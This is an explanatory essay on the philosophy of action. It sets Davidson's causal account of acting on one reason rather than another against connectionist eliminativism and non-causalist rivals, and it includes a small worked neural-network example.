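# Acting on one reason rather than another in distributed neural networks

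## What does it mean to act on one reason and not another?

Acting on a reason means doing something because of that reason. Philosophers distinguish this from merely having a reason, because a person can have two reasons for the same act and act on only one of them. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the action. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, described a class of artificial neural networks in which they thought it made no sense to ask which stored belief caused an output. If human memory works like those networks, the distinction between acting on a reason and merely having it is in doubt. Researchers can now change the internal values of a running network, and such experiments might show which belief caused the network's output.

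Ramsey and colleagues illustrate the everyday distinction with Alice, who goes to her office. She wants to send some e-mail and believes she can do it from there. She also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes he will be there. Either desire, with the belief that goes with it, might have led her to go, and the question is which one did.

Alice may have gone only to see the assistant, only because of the e-mail, or for both reasons. According to Ramsey and colleagues, common sense treats the question of which reasons moved her on this occasion as an empirical one that could in principle be answered. There might also be no fact of the matter, in which case the question would stay open however much anyone learned about Alice, but common sense leaves little room for that possibility.

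A reason here consists of a desire and a belief that some action would serve it. Alice *has* a reason when she has both, whether or not she acts on it. She *acts on* a reason when she does something because of it, not merely while having it. A *sufficient reason* is one that would have led to the action even if the agent had had no other. It can be petty or foolish. Alice's e-mail is a sufficient reason if she would have gone in to send it on a day when she had no assistant to see, but that does not settle whether she acted on it today.

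Not all philosophers take a person's reasons to be her own mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes this as a minority view, though it was dominant until about the end of the last century. Many now hold that Alice's reason is a fact or a proposition, such as that the assistant is at the office, rather than her belief in it. The dispute matters for other purposes but very little for this one, because even if Alice's reason is the fact about the assistant, we still have to explain what it is for her to have gone in light of that fact and not the fact about e-mail. The same entry gives the example of someone who hoovers early in the morning, knowing that she will have no time later and that the noise will annoy her inconsiderate neighbour. She may act on both considerations, or have both in mind and act on only one, and the carpet will be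 equally clean either way.

### Two stones and a bottle

A standard example in the philosophy of causation has the same structure, without the complication of mental causes. In Ned Hall's version, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's then passes through the place where the bottle stood. Had Suzy not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. This is *pre-emption*, in which one cause produces the effect and a second, which would otherwise have produced it, does not operate. If the two rocks instead land together, each hard enough to break the bottle alone, the case is one of *overdetermination*, in which two causes both operate and each is enough for the effect.

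Suppose Alice wished both to see her assistant and to send e-mail, and she went to the office. If the first wish caused her to go while the second was inactive but would otherwise have done so, the case is one of pre-emption. If both wishes were active and either would have been enough, it is overdetermination. In a third case, she acted on both wishes, but each was too weak to get her out of the house alone and only the two together were strong enough.

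Asking what would have happened otherwise does not settle such cases. Suzy broke the bottle, but with Billy standing by, it would have shattered even if she had not thrown. This makes the sentence "if Suzy had not thrown, the bottle would not have shattered" false. Such a sentence, about what would have happened if things had been different, is called a *counterfactual*. David Lewis built a theory of causation on counterfactuals in 1973, starting from the idea that without the cause, the effect would usually have been absent. He was still revising the theory to deal with cases like this one in 2000.

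The same problem arises for Alice. Suppose that each of her reasons was sufficient. Then she would still have gone if she had not wanted to see the assistant, and she would still have gone if she had not wanted to send e-mail. Both claims are true whether she went for the assistant, for the e-mail, or for both. We could therefore know exactly what she would have done without one wish or the other and still not know why she went.

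Something more than prediction is needed, and the usual candidate is an *intervention*. To intervene on a system is to set one part of it to a chosen value from outside, cutting that part off from whatever normally fixes it, while the rest runs on as before. The computer scientist Judea Pearl speaks of surgery. The rocks show how it works, because three rules describe them completely:

- Suzy's rock hits if she throws it.
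- Billy's rock hits if he throws it and Suzy's has not already hit.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

Both children throw. If we make Suzy's rock miss even though she threw it, Billy's rock hits by the second rule and the bottle shatters by the third, which is the same unhelpful result as before. Intervening in two places distinguishes the cause from the backup, which the simple counterfactual could not do. If we stop Suzy's throw and also hold Billy's rock to what it actually did, which was to miss, the bottle survives. If we instead stop Billy's throw and hold Suzy's rock to its actual hit, the bottle still shatters.

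This success depends on each child's throw having its own intermediate event, a rock hitting or missing, before the shattering. We can therefore hold Billy's rock fixed without affecting Suzy's. To run the same test on Alice, an experimenter would need a separate state inside her for each reason, one that comes between the wish and the walk to the office and can be changed without disturbing the other. Neural networks cast doubt on whether minds have such parts.

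### Units, weights and what a network stores

A neural network consists of many simple computing elements, called *units*, joined by connections. At any moment each unit has a numerical value, its *activation*. Each connection has a *weight*, a number that determines how strongly one unit influences the other. In the simplest design, a unit multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds into it by the weight on the connection, then adds up the results. Many networks also add a constant, the unit's *bias*, and pass the total through a further formula. The modeller feeds in a question or a picture by setting the activations of the *input units*. The numbers spread along the connections, often through *hidden units* in between, to the *output units*, where the modeller reads off the result.

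Activations last only while the network is processing one input, but the weights remain. So if a network can hold anything like a lasting belief, the kind Alice still has when she is asleep, the weights must determine it. Programmers usually train the network rather than choose the weights themselves. They present an example, compare the output with the one they wanted, let a rule adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, and go on to the next example.

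*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes the simplest way for a network to represent things, a *local representation*, which uses one unit for each thing represented. If Alice's network had a unit reserved for the belief about the assistant, one could check whether that unit was active as she set out. Training often produces *distributed storage* instead, in which each weight helps to encode many items and each item is spread over many weights. *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985) presents a model in which an event's memory trace is a change in connection strengths, and the traces of separate events are superimposed.

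Three units are enough to show a network acting on one reason and not another. Suppose two input units feed one output unit, and an output above 0.5 counts as "yes". Asking whether Alice can send e-mail from the office sets the two inputs to 1 and 0.5, and asking whether her assistant is at the office sets them to 0.5 and 1. Training should bring the output to 0.9 for both questions.

Both weights start at zero, so the e-mail question gives an output of 0, which is 0.9 too low. The training rule changes each weight by 0.8 times the error times the activation on that connection. The first weight rises by 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.72 and the second by 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36. The e-mail question now gives the correct output, 0.72 × 1 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.9. The assistant question already gives 0.72, although the network has not been trained on it. One correction for the assistant question brings its output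 to 0.9 and moves the weights to 0.792 and 0.504, but it also raises the e-mail output to 1.044, which then needs correcting. Each correction changes the other output by less than the previous one did, and the weights settle at 0.6 and 0.6.

| State of the network | First weight | Second weight | E-mail answer | Assistant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one step on the e-mail question | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
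| After full training on both | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Assistant's share of the training subtracted | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Both weights reset together | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The trained network has no separate weight for the belief about the assistant. During training, the e-mail question added 0.4 to the first weight and 0.2 to the second, while the assistant question added 0.2 and 0.4. Each connection now multiplies its input by the total, 0.6. Subtracting the assistant question's contributions removes the "yes" to that question, but it also removes the "yes" to the e-mail question, whose answer falls to 0.5. Changing either weight alone shifts both answers.

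In the last row of the table, however, weights of 1 and −0.2 leave the e-mail answer unchanged and turn the assistant answer into a "no". It is therefore possible to remove one item from distributed storage and keep another, but doing so takes a coordinated change across the weights, and in a network with thousands of weights nobody would find that change by inspecting them.

Common sense treats beliefs as *functionally discrete*, which means that each can be gained or lost, and can also be active or idle, separately from the others. Removal covers only gaining and losing. When the trained network is given the e-mail question, it computes 0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5, and the item about the assistant helped set both weights. The sum has no third term for that item that could have been on or off, so it gives no way to tell whether the item was active or idle in that answer.

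### Eliminativism about beliefs

*Eliminativism* about a kind of thing is the claim that there are no things of that kind. Everyone is an eliminativist about something. Ramsey and colleagues give the examples of witches, whom people once blamed for local calamities, and of phlogiston and caloric fluid, which scientists used to explain burning and heat and later gave up. Eliminativism about beliefs is the claim that the beliefs and desires people use to explain one another every day do not exist. Its defenders regard these everyday explanations as part of a theory, which Churchland calls "folk psychology" in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, and they expect a better theory to replace it.

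Replacing our theory of beliefs would not by itself show that beliefs do not exist. Copernicus overturned Ptolemy's astronomy, but the planets Ptolemy described still exist. Temperature also survived a change of theory, and physicists now understand it as the mean kinetic energy of molecules. Caloric did not survive, because nothing in the new theory was enough like the elastic fluid that the old theory described. Ramsey and colleagues concede that no one has a general rule for telling these cases apart. One has to judge whether anything in the new theory is enough like what the old theory posited to count as the same thing.

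Ramsey, Stich and Garon argue that folk psychology is committed to *propositional modularity*, the view that beliefs and desires are functionally discrete, have meaning, and cause other mental states and behaviour. Suppose the best theory of human memory turns out to be a network with widely distributed storage, like the ones they trained on sixteen and seventeen short sentences. Such a network would hold the information that the assistant is at the office and would answer questions about him correctly, but it would contain no separate state that was active in Alice on Monday and inactive on Tuesday. If a belief must be able to be active on one occasion and inactive on another, then on this theory beliefs do not exist, just as caloric does not.

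The argument is conditional on human memory being such a network. Ramsey and colleagues do not argue that it is, and in 1990 they thought it too early to tell. They also point out that a reader who finds it preposterous to deny that Alice has beliefs may instead conclude that her memory does not work that way.

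## Why did Davidson think the difference must be causal?

When Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many of his contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not cause anything. In an example from Candlish and Damnjanovic's *Reasons, Actions, and the Will* (2013), Gilbert kneels because he has decided to propose to Gertrude. These philosophers denied that this explanation cites the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Many of them followed Ludwig Wittgenstein, and they argued that reasons, unlike ordinary causes, justify actions, and that people normally know their own reasons without gathering evidence but need evidence to learn about causes.

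Davidson thought they had left something out. *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001) reprints the paper with later essays in which he extended, defended and partly retracted the theory.

### A want and a belief that fit the action

Davidson held that anyone who acts for a reason has a pair of states like Alice's desire and belief, which he called the person's *primary reason*. The first is a *pro attitude* towards actions of a certain kind, and the second is a belief that the action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, urges, moral principles, economic prejudices and passing whims. They need not involve approval. Davidson gave the example of a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never thinks it worth doing, even at the moment he gives in. The word "desire" can stand for any pro attitude.

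A reason explains an action only under some descriptions of it. A man flips a switch, which turns on the light and alerts a prowler he doesn't know is there. Davidson counted flipping the switch, turning on the light and alerting the prowler as one action with several descriptions. The man's wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler. Much of Davidson's later theory depends on this distinction between an event and the ways people describe it.

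### How the argument runs

Davidson began from the difference between having a reason and acting on it. His opponents could reply that a reason explains an action by justifying it, and that this kind of explanation has nothing to do with causes. Davidson asked what they meant by justifying. If they meant only that the agent's beliefs and attitudes make sense of the action, they hadn't distinguished the reason Alice acted on from the one she merely had, since both make sense of her trip. If they also meant that she went *because* of one of them, they still had to explain that "because".

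Davidson gave the same answer to A. I. Melden, whose example was a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. Melden thought that we explain the movement by its setting: the man is approaching a turn, he knows he ought to signal, he knows how to, and he raises his arm. Davidson objected that this gives the driver a reason to raise his arm but does not show that he acted on that reason, since the whole description could also be true of a driver who was waving to a friend.

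Davidson's positive argument is an inference to the best explanation, as Queloz (2018) points out in *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism*.

1. A person can have a reason for an action and perform the action without acting on that reason.
2. There must therefore be some difference between acting on a reason and doing the same thing while merely having it.
3. The difference cannot lie in what the agent believes and wants, or in how well this supports the action, because all of that can be the same in both cases.
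4. If a reason that someone acts on causes the action, and a reason she merely has does not, that would account for the difference.
5. Nobody has proposed another account that does so as well.
6. The reasons people act on are therefore probably causes of their actions.

*Davidson's challenge* is the demand that anyone who rejects the conclusion that the difference is causal say what else it consists in. Queloz distinguishes the question of how anyone tells which reason moved Alice from the question of what makes it true that one of them did. The argument concerns the second question. Asking Alice may be an excellent way of telling which reason moved her, but it does not follow that her answer is what makes it true.

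Davidson's argument can start from just the possibility that someone has a reason for an action and performs it, but not for that reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* starts from the stronger claim that only one of our many reasons is the reason we acted.

In Davidson's example, you poison Charles wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way, and you may be wrong about which motive made you do it. Davidson used the case against philosophers who argued that reasons cannot be causes because people know their own reasons infallibly. It also supports his premise that there is a difference to explain, since your sincere opinion does not settle which motive moved you. His explanation of how we usually get it right is weaker. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, notes that Davidson showed only that knowing a cause without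 evidence is possible, which does little to make such knowledge intelligible.

Davidson's argument depends on there being no better rival, so he stated his conclusion conditionally. He said that "failing a satisfactory alternative" a causal scheme was the only one that promised to account for the connection between reasons and actions. An opponent could defeat the argument by producing an alternative, and Queloz thinks that Wittgenstein's followers have one, based on what the agent says and on the wider pattern of her behaviour. An opponent could also deny that people with two reasons ever definitely act on only one, which would leave nothing to explain. Less obviously, an opponent could grant that there is no rival but argue that causation doesn't distinguish the reason someone acts on from the other reason either. Most of the material for that objection comes from Davidson himself.

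Even if Davidson's argument succeeds, it may establish less than he concluded. In *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, Alvarez (2013) distinguishes the claim that reasons *explain* actions causally from the claim that reasons *are* causes, meaning mental states or events that produce a bodily movement. Some philosophers accept that the "because" in "she went because she wanted to see him" is causal, but deny that her reason was something inside her that caused her to go. Davidson accepted both claims, and only the second constrains what goes on inside Alice.

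### Beliefs that are years old

Davidson considered the objection that a primary reason can't be a cause, because it consists of a belief and an attitude, which are states, whereas causes are events. A state is a lasting condition, like being tired or believing that Paris is in France. An event happens at a particular time.

Davidson replied that we often give states as causes. A plate breaks because it had a crack, or a plane crashes on take-off because the air was too hot. But he conceded that a state causes something only if an event also happens, such as someone knocking the plate. For actions, he argued that the event can be the beginning of a state, which is an event even though the state itself is not. A desire to hurt your feelings may spring up at the moment you anger me, and I may start wanting a melon just when I see one.

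This works well for the melon, but people often act on old beliefs. Suppose Alice learned three years ago that her assistant is at the office on Mondays. If coming to believe this caused her to go in this Monday, the cause would be three years old. The same event also preceded every Monday since then when she stayed home, so something must have happened this Monday to make the difference.

Melden's driver has a standing wish to arrive safely, and Davidson agreed that this wish is not an event. But at some moment the driver noticed his turn coming up, and Davidson thought this noticing was the event that led him to signal. This suggests that the event in Alice's case might be her remembering that it is Monday. Davidson admitted that sometimes we cannot name any such event. He compared this to a bridge that collapses from a structural defect, where we are sure that something set off the collapse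 but do not know what.

But the triggering event may not be specific to one reason. Suppose Alice sees on the clock that it is nine and leaves the house. Seeing the time caused her to leave, but it fits both her wish to send e-mail and her wish to see her assistant, so finding that event would not tell us which reason she acted on.

When someone sets down a plate with two cracks too hard and it breaks, the blow triggers the break, but we can still tell from the pieces which crack the plate broke along. If Alice's case is similar, one of her standing states contributed to the effect of seeing the clock and the other did not. Perhaps seeing the clock made her think of her assistant, which would be a further event belonging to only one of the reasons. Or perhaps she had no such thought, and the standing state merely influenced what seeing the clock led to.

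Davidson did not choose between saying that reasons cause actions as events do and saying that they do so only as background conditions, and Alvarez calls him "somewhat equivocal" on the question. In a 1973 essay he treated the desires and beliefs themselves as the cause, and added that anyone who wanted an event could speak instead of *coming to have* them. For most purposes the difference is a technicality, but when a person has two long-standing reasons, it determines what sort of fact could make it true that she acted on one and not the other.

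### The climber who lets go

In the same 1973 essay, "Freedom to Act", Davidson described a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This want and belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens and the other man falls.

The climber had a primary reason to let go, and it caused his hands to let go. Yet he did not let go for that reason, because he did not choose to let go at all. Philosophers call cases like this *deviant causal chains*, because the reason causes the behavior it supports, but in the wrong way. The same could happen to Alice. Suppose she wants to see her assistant but has decided to go to the dentist. She is thinking about him so hard that she boards the wrong bus, which takes her to the office. Her wish to see him caused her to get there, but she did not go there in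 order to see him.

Sometimes the odd part of the causal route lies outside the agent. In an example Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses by a mile, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample his intended victim to death. David Armstrong had proposed handling such cases by requiring that events roughly follow the route the agent had in mind when he reasoned about what to do. The shooter planned to kill with a bullet, so his case fails this requirement. The requirement doesn't help with the climber, because his case goes wrong between his reason and the movement of his hands, and agents have no plan for how a want moves their fingers.

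Davidson considered requiring that the original want and belief cause the climber to want to loosen his hold, and that this further want cause the loosening. This does not help, because the further want might also loosen his grip by making him nervous. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if they are to be the agent's reasons for it.

So Davidson thought that an agent acts on a reason only if the reason causes the action, but that this is not enough. Speaks observes that even the 1963 paper claimed only a necessary condition. Davidson still hoped then to find a sufficient one, but he gave up that hope in the introduction to his collected essays.

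The story of Oedipus illustrates both points. In the legend, he kills his father at a crossroads without knowing who he is. He might have had good reasons for killing his father and still not have acted on them, which is the ordinary case of an idle reason. Davidson then imagined an Oedipus who is hurrying along the road, intent on killing his father, when a surly old man blocks his way. Oedipus kills the old man, who is in fact his father, so that he can continue. His desire to kill his father is among the causes of the killing, but his reason for killing the old man is to clear the road.

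The philosopher Brewer says that in the climber's case, the connection by which the belief and desire *justify* letting go played no causal part. The thought unnerved the climber, and a thought that gave him no reason to let go, such as that the rope was fraying, might have unnerved him just as much. Davidson also thought that a reason must cause an action in a rational way, and wrote that "a reason is a rational cause". But he doubted that anyone could say what that way was in terms of belief, desire and cause alone, without further notions such as a good reason for believing something.

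This weakens Davidson's 1963 argument, because his explanation now includes the phrase "in the right way". If the only way to explain that phrase is to say "in the way reasons cause actions when people act on them", his account presupposes what it set out to explain. Queloz presses this point against causal theories in general, but it does not make them useless. If one of Alice's reasons had no effect and the other led her to the office in the normal way, the two still differ in whether they caused her to go, even if nobody can define "the normal way". The climber example shows only that causation cannot be the whole difference.

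### Anomalous monism

Another objection started from David Hume's view, which many philosophers shared, that if one thing causes another, some general law connects things of those kinds. But there seem to be no reliable laws about what people do when they have a given reason. For example, people with a strong wish to see their assistants often stay at home.

Davidson answered that we can know that one event caused another without knowing any law that covers them. When we see a rock break a window, we are certain of the cause, although we could not state a law that predicts which blows break which windows. The law also need not use the words we use to describe the events. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Then the event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, but the relevant law would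 concern things like pressure and wind speed, not newspaper pages.

In "Mental Events" (1970) he developed this into a general view of mind and body. He began from three principles that seem to conflict.

- Some mental events cause physical events or result from them. If someone sank the *Bismarck*, for example, his perceptions and decisions played a part in sinking it.
- Whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers the two.
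- No strict laws allow us to predict or explain mental events.

If Alice's remembering her assistant caused her legs to move, the first two principles seem to imply a law about remembering, which the third forbids. Davidson's solution is that causes and effects are particular events, whereas laws apply to events *as described in certain words*. Since the remembering caused the movement, a strict law covers both events under some description. By the third principle, that description cannot use "remembering her assistant" or any other mental term. It must be a physical description, and an event with a physical description is a physical event. So the remembering is also an event in Alice's body.

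Davidson called this view *anomalous monism*. It is *monism* because it counts only one kind of event, and *anomalous*, meaning "not governed by law", because mental events fall under no strict laws when we describe them as mental. On this view, Alice's remembering her assistant last Monday may be a quite different kind of brain event from her remembering him today. Someone could know everything about the physics of her brain and still be unable to tell which events were rememberings.

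Davidson thought there could be no strict laws about the mind because of how we attribute beliefs. We fit each belief together with the person's other beliefs, her wishes and what she says, and we revise the whole picture as we learn more, trying to make her largely consistent. He argued that nothing in physics corresponds to this demand for rationality. A correlation between a belief and a brain state might hold for a long time and be useful, as it is useful to know that burned children avoid flames, but we could never refine it into a law like those of physics. He said that his argument for this was not a proof.

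### If the content does no work

The newspaper example creates a difficulty for Davidson. The event reported on page 5 caused the catastrophe, but its being reported there contributed nothing, since the hurricane would have done the same damage if the *Times* had ignored it. The strict law that connects Alice's remembering with the movement of her legs mentions only physical features, so perhaps the fact that the event was a memory *of her assistant* makes as little difference as the page number. The view that mental features have physical causes but no effects of their own is called *epiphenomenalism*, and Hornsby notes that a whole literature attributes it to Davidson against his wishes.

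Davidson had already replied in "Mental Events", where he wrote that causation is a relation between individual events "no matter how described". If Alice's remembering is a certain brain event, and that brain event caused her legs to move, then her remembering caused the movement, because they are the same event. On this view it is a mistake to ask whether it did so *as* a mental event or *as* a physical one. Davidson also held that two events cannot differ mentally without differing physically. A defender can use this to distinguish a memory's content from a page number. The hurricane would have been the same if the newspaper had reported it on a different page, whereas a memory of something else would have to be a physically different event, and might therefore have had different effects.

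Hutto (1999), in *A cause for concern*, argues that only one reading of Davidson's reply keeps anomalous monism stable, and that on this reading the theory can no longer explain the connection between reasons and actions. Davidson had brought in causes to explain that connection.

How much this matters depends on how many events there are. Suppose that Alice's thought of her assistant and her thought of her e-mail are two events, and that only the first caused her to go. Then Davidson can say which reason she didn't act on without asking whether anything happened in virtue of its content, because the two events differ in what they caused. But suppose that a single event took place in her when she saw the clock, and that we could correctly describe it either as her recalling that her assistant would be in or as her recalling that she could send e-mail. That event caused her to leave. Davidson's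 causal relation holds between events however we describe them, so it can't make it true that she went for the assistant and not for the e-mail, and his theory would not meet his own challenge.

### What must there be inside the agent?

Davidson did not think his theory needed a separate inner state for every belief, which becomes active when the person uses that belief. In "The Material Mind" (1973) he imagined that scientists had built an artificial man, Art, who was physically indistinguishable from a natural one. They would understand every physical process in Art, but Davidson denied that this would require them to match particular mechanisms to particular beliefs. To find out what Art believed, they would have to watch him and interpret him as they would anyone else. Queloz quotes Davidson saying in 1999 that beliefs and intentions are not "little entities lodged in the brain".

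In the same essay, however, he made a more demanding claim, using the example of Hume's admission, in an appendix to his *Treatise*, that he could not reconcile two of his theses. Hume made the admission because he had a certain belief and wanted to reveal it. Davidson argued that if we identify this action with a physical event, the causal history of that event must include events or states that *are* the belief and the desire.

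These statements are compatible if we distinguish a lasting mechanism that does the same job many times from what occurs on a single occasion. Davidson's theory requires that whenever Alice acts on a reason, her having that reason or calling it to mind is a particular event or state that has a physical description and is among the causes of her action. That event or state need not resemble the ones that played the same role last week, and nobody needs to be able to find it.

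When Alice has two reasons to go to the office and acts on only one, Davidson's theory also requires that the state or event belonging to that reason be distinct, at least on that occasion, from whatever belongs to the other. A single item cannot both cause her to go and fail to do so. This requirement is weaker than propositional modularity, because she need not be able to gain or lose each belief separately, but one belief must be able to cause her action while the other does not. A memory that contained only one state for both beliefs would still be physical and could still cause her to go, so it would satisfy anomalous monism. But nothing in it would make it true that she went because of the assistant and not because of the e-mail.

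## Can the difference be drawn without causes?

Davidson's argument depends on there being no good rival to the causal account, and several philosophers have since proposed rivals. They agree that Alice may have gone to the office to see her assistant and not to send e-mail, but none of them explains this by saying that one wish caused her trip and the other did not.

Rejecting causes can mean rejecting any of three claims that Davidson made together and that Capraru separates in *Why are people often rational?*. *Basic causalism* is the claim that the reasons people act on cause their actions. *Essential causalism* is the claim that causing the action is what makes a reason the one the person acted on. *Conceptual causalism* is the claim that "acting for a reason" partly means being caused to act. A philosopher can accept basic causalism and reject the other two. Alice's wish to see her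 assistant might have caused her trip, while some other relation between the wish and the trip made it the reason she went. Davidson's challenge concerns essential causalism, because the challenge is to say what the difference between her two reasons consists in.

### Where Alice would have gone instead

George Wilson and Scott Sehon hold that we explain an action by the goal at which the agent directs it, which philosophers call a *teleological* explanation. On this view, Alice acted on her wish to see her assistant if she directed her trip at seeing him. Causalists also give teleological explanations, and *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation* (Barry 2009) defines causalism as the view that explanations of intentional action are both causal and teleological. A causalist will say that directing a trip at a goal consists in the right desire and belief causing the trip, which Wilson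 and Sehon reject.

Non-causalists differ in how much of causalism they reject. The lecture notes *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism* quote Wilson as saying that Davidson holds, and non-causalists deny, that when someone acts for a reason, her having that reason is a cause of the action. According to Capraru, Sehon denies the claim outright, while Wilson hinted that it might be true and mainly objected to conceptual causalism. In *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, Löhrer (2016) defends a related view, that the explanation names a value the agent's conduct aims at. For Alice this might be the value of talking a problem through with someone who understands it.

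Sehon judges which goal an agent has by what she would have done in other circumstances. Suppose Alice learns by phone on her way to the office that her assistant is working in the library today. If she was going in to see him, we would expect her to change course for the library. If she was going in to send e-mail, we would expect her to carry on to the office. This test can separate two sufficient reasons, unlike asking whether she would have gone without one of her wishes, because someone pursuing a goal usually adjusts her route when the goal moves.

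Alfred Mele, a causalist, objects that an agent's behaviour may fit both goals while only one of them moves her. Alice leaves at nine, takes the bus and walks into the building, and each step serves both goals equally well. In *On an imaginary dialogue between a causalist and an anti-causalist*, D'Oro (2019) has a character argue Mele's side by asking what makes it true that someone acted for a given reason. Alice's movements do not settle the question. A causalist can answer that what moved her makes it true, but Sehon cannot.

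Sehon can point to what an agent would have done in other circumstances, but Mele has a case in which the agent's behaviour would have followed his goal even though he is not acting. As a review of Sehon's *Free Will and Action Explanation* describes it, a man called Norm is about to climb a ladder to fetch his hat from the roof when Martians stop him from acting and move his limbs just as he had planned to. Had he changed his plan, they would have given him back control. So his body goes up the ladder towards the hat, and it would have gone elsewhere had he come to believe the hat was elsewhere. But Norm is not climbing the ladder, so he is not climbing it in order to fetch his hat.

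The Martians are a problem for causalists as well. Norm's wish for his hat helps cause his movements, since the Martians read his plan and carry it out. A causalist has to say that the wish causes the movements in the wrong way, and Davidson despaired of explaining what the right way is. Sehon's defenders can add that Norm would still be climbing if a device, such as an artificial nerve, carried out his plans faithfully enough. No theory makes it obvious how to distinguish such a device from an interfering Martian.

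Sehon holds that it is a basic fact that Alice had one goal and not the other. As Fritts describes his position in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, what an agent is aiming at is a fact about the world that we cannot reduce to facts about causes. What Alice would have done is then evidence of her aim. This view meets Davidson's demand for a difference between the two reasons, but it does not explain what aiming at something consists in. Capraru observes that causalists may reasonably deny that there is any such irreducible purpose in nature.

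Even as evidence, the test can mislead, because changing the circumstances to find out which reason was active can activate a different one. Suppose Alice cares more about seeing her assistant than about her e-mail, but this morning only the e-mail crossed her mind. If someone now phoned to tell her that the assistant was in the library, she would go there, and we would wrongly conclude that she had set out to see him. She would have thought of him only because of the call.

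### An intention that goes along with the trip

Carl Ginet locates the difference in what the agent intends as she acts. On his account, Alice made the trip to see the assistant if she intended this trip to satisfy her wish to see him. She must have the intention while she acts, and it must be about this particular action, but it need not cause the action. If she also wanted to send e-mail but did not intend the trip to serve that purpose, she had that reason but did not act on it. Ginet defends this account only for free actions and is willing to consider a causal account of the others.

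Ginet's answer assumes very little, since everyone already accepts that intentions exist and are about something. Unlike Sehon, he does not have to add purposes to nature. Capraru, although a causalist, thinks that Ginet's criterion meets Davidson's challenge "rather easily".

A causalist will ask whether the intention could have as little effect on the action as the unused reason. Suppose Alice sets out only to send e-mail. Halfway there, she realises that the trip will also let her see her assistant, and she forms the intention that it should. But if a colleague rang to say that the e-mail was no longer needed, she would get off the bus and go home. By Ginet's criterion, she is now also travelling to see her assistant, yet that intention seems to have nothing to do with why she is still on the bus.

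Ginet's defender can say that in this case Alice does not intend to see him by going in, but only expects to, as a driver expects to wear out his tyres without driving for that purpose. That seems right, but it relies on what Alice would do if the e-mail fell through to determine what she intends. If the difference between intending a result and expecting it depends on such facts, Ginet needs the same kind of counterfactual as Sehon, and any doubts about those counterfactuals apply to his account too.

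### What Alice would say, and what fits her life

Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that people know what they are doing intentionally, and why, without observing themselves. Alice doesn't work out from the bus route that she is on her way to see her assistant. Anscombe called this *practical knowledge* and thought it differed from other knowledge in how it can be wrong. If someone writes one word while thinking he is writing another, the mistake is in the writing, not the thought. Similarly, if you tell me that you are going to bed at midnight, I don't contradict you by saying that you never keep such resolutions, but I do by saying that I am going to stop you.

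Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, turns this into a criterion, on which the reason someone acts on is the one that figures in her practical knowledge of what she is doing. If Alice knows in this way that she is going in to see her assistant, then that is why she is going, and she has the other reason but does not act on it. She need not have deliberated, because people can act intentionally on the spur of the moment and still know why.

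Davidson doubted that agents always have practical knowledge of what they are doing intentionally. A man pressing hard on a page to make ten legible carbon copies may not know whether he is succeeding, but if he is, he is making them intentionally. Michael Thompson replies that practical knowledge concerns what a person is *doing*, and that the man can be making ten copies even if this attempt fails, as long as he can try again. Kietzmann does not claim that this reply settles the matter, and a man with only one sheet of carbon paper, who cannot try again, remains a problem for it.

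Self-deception is a more serious difficulty for the criterion. In Kietzmann's example, Adrian gives money to his friend Betty, who is in financial trouble, and sincerely thinks he does it to help her. He really does it to look generous, but he can't admit this to himself. The reason in his practical knowledge is therefore the wrong one. Davidson could say that Adrian's mind is divided, with one part supplying the flattering reason and another containing the reason that causes the action.

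The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright had earlier held a view like Anscombe's, but from the mid-1970s onwards he proposed the broader view that a person acts on the reason that best helps us understand the action. The agent's own account carries great weight, and asking her is normally the simplest way to find out. But an explanation must also fit her character, her opinions and the other things she does. Ideally, the agent shares the interpreter's understanding.

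Suppose Alice says that she goes to the office for the e-mail. Her friends point out that she answers e-mail from her kitchen all week and goes in only on days when her assistant is there. After some resistance, she agrees that she goes in because of her assistant. Von Wright thought that she is then connecting her action with her motives in a new way, not discovering what had been moving her all along. He also thought that if we call the new account truer, we mean only that it fits more of the facts about her life.

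The causalist objects that a good story about Alice may not be true. Queloz's distinction between how we tell which reason moved her and what makes it true that it did applies here. Mele draws a comparison with fiction. We can ask why a character in a novel went to the office and pick the motive that makes the best sense of her, but there are no facts beyond the story that could make our answer wrong. Alice has real psychological processes, and Mele thinks that an account that leaves them out treats her like a fictional character.

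Kietzmann finds a reply in von Wright's claim that two separate connections are present when someone acts, one between her movements and earlier events in her nerves and muscles, and another between her action and her reasons, which we find by understanding her. Kietzmann adds that an action and the movement that goes with it need not be the same event. Von Wright also held that the causal inquiry presupposes the rational one, since nobody can look for the neural causes of Alice's going to see her assistant before recognising that this is what she is doing. He concluded that the causal connection cannot be what makes the rational explanation true.

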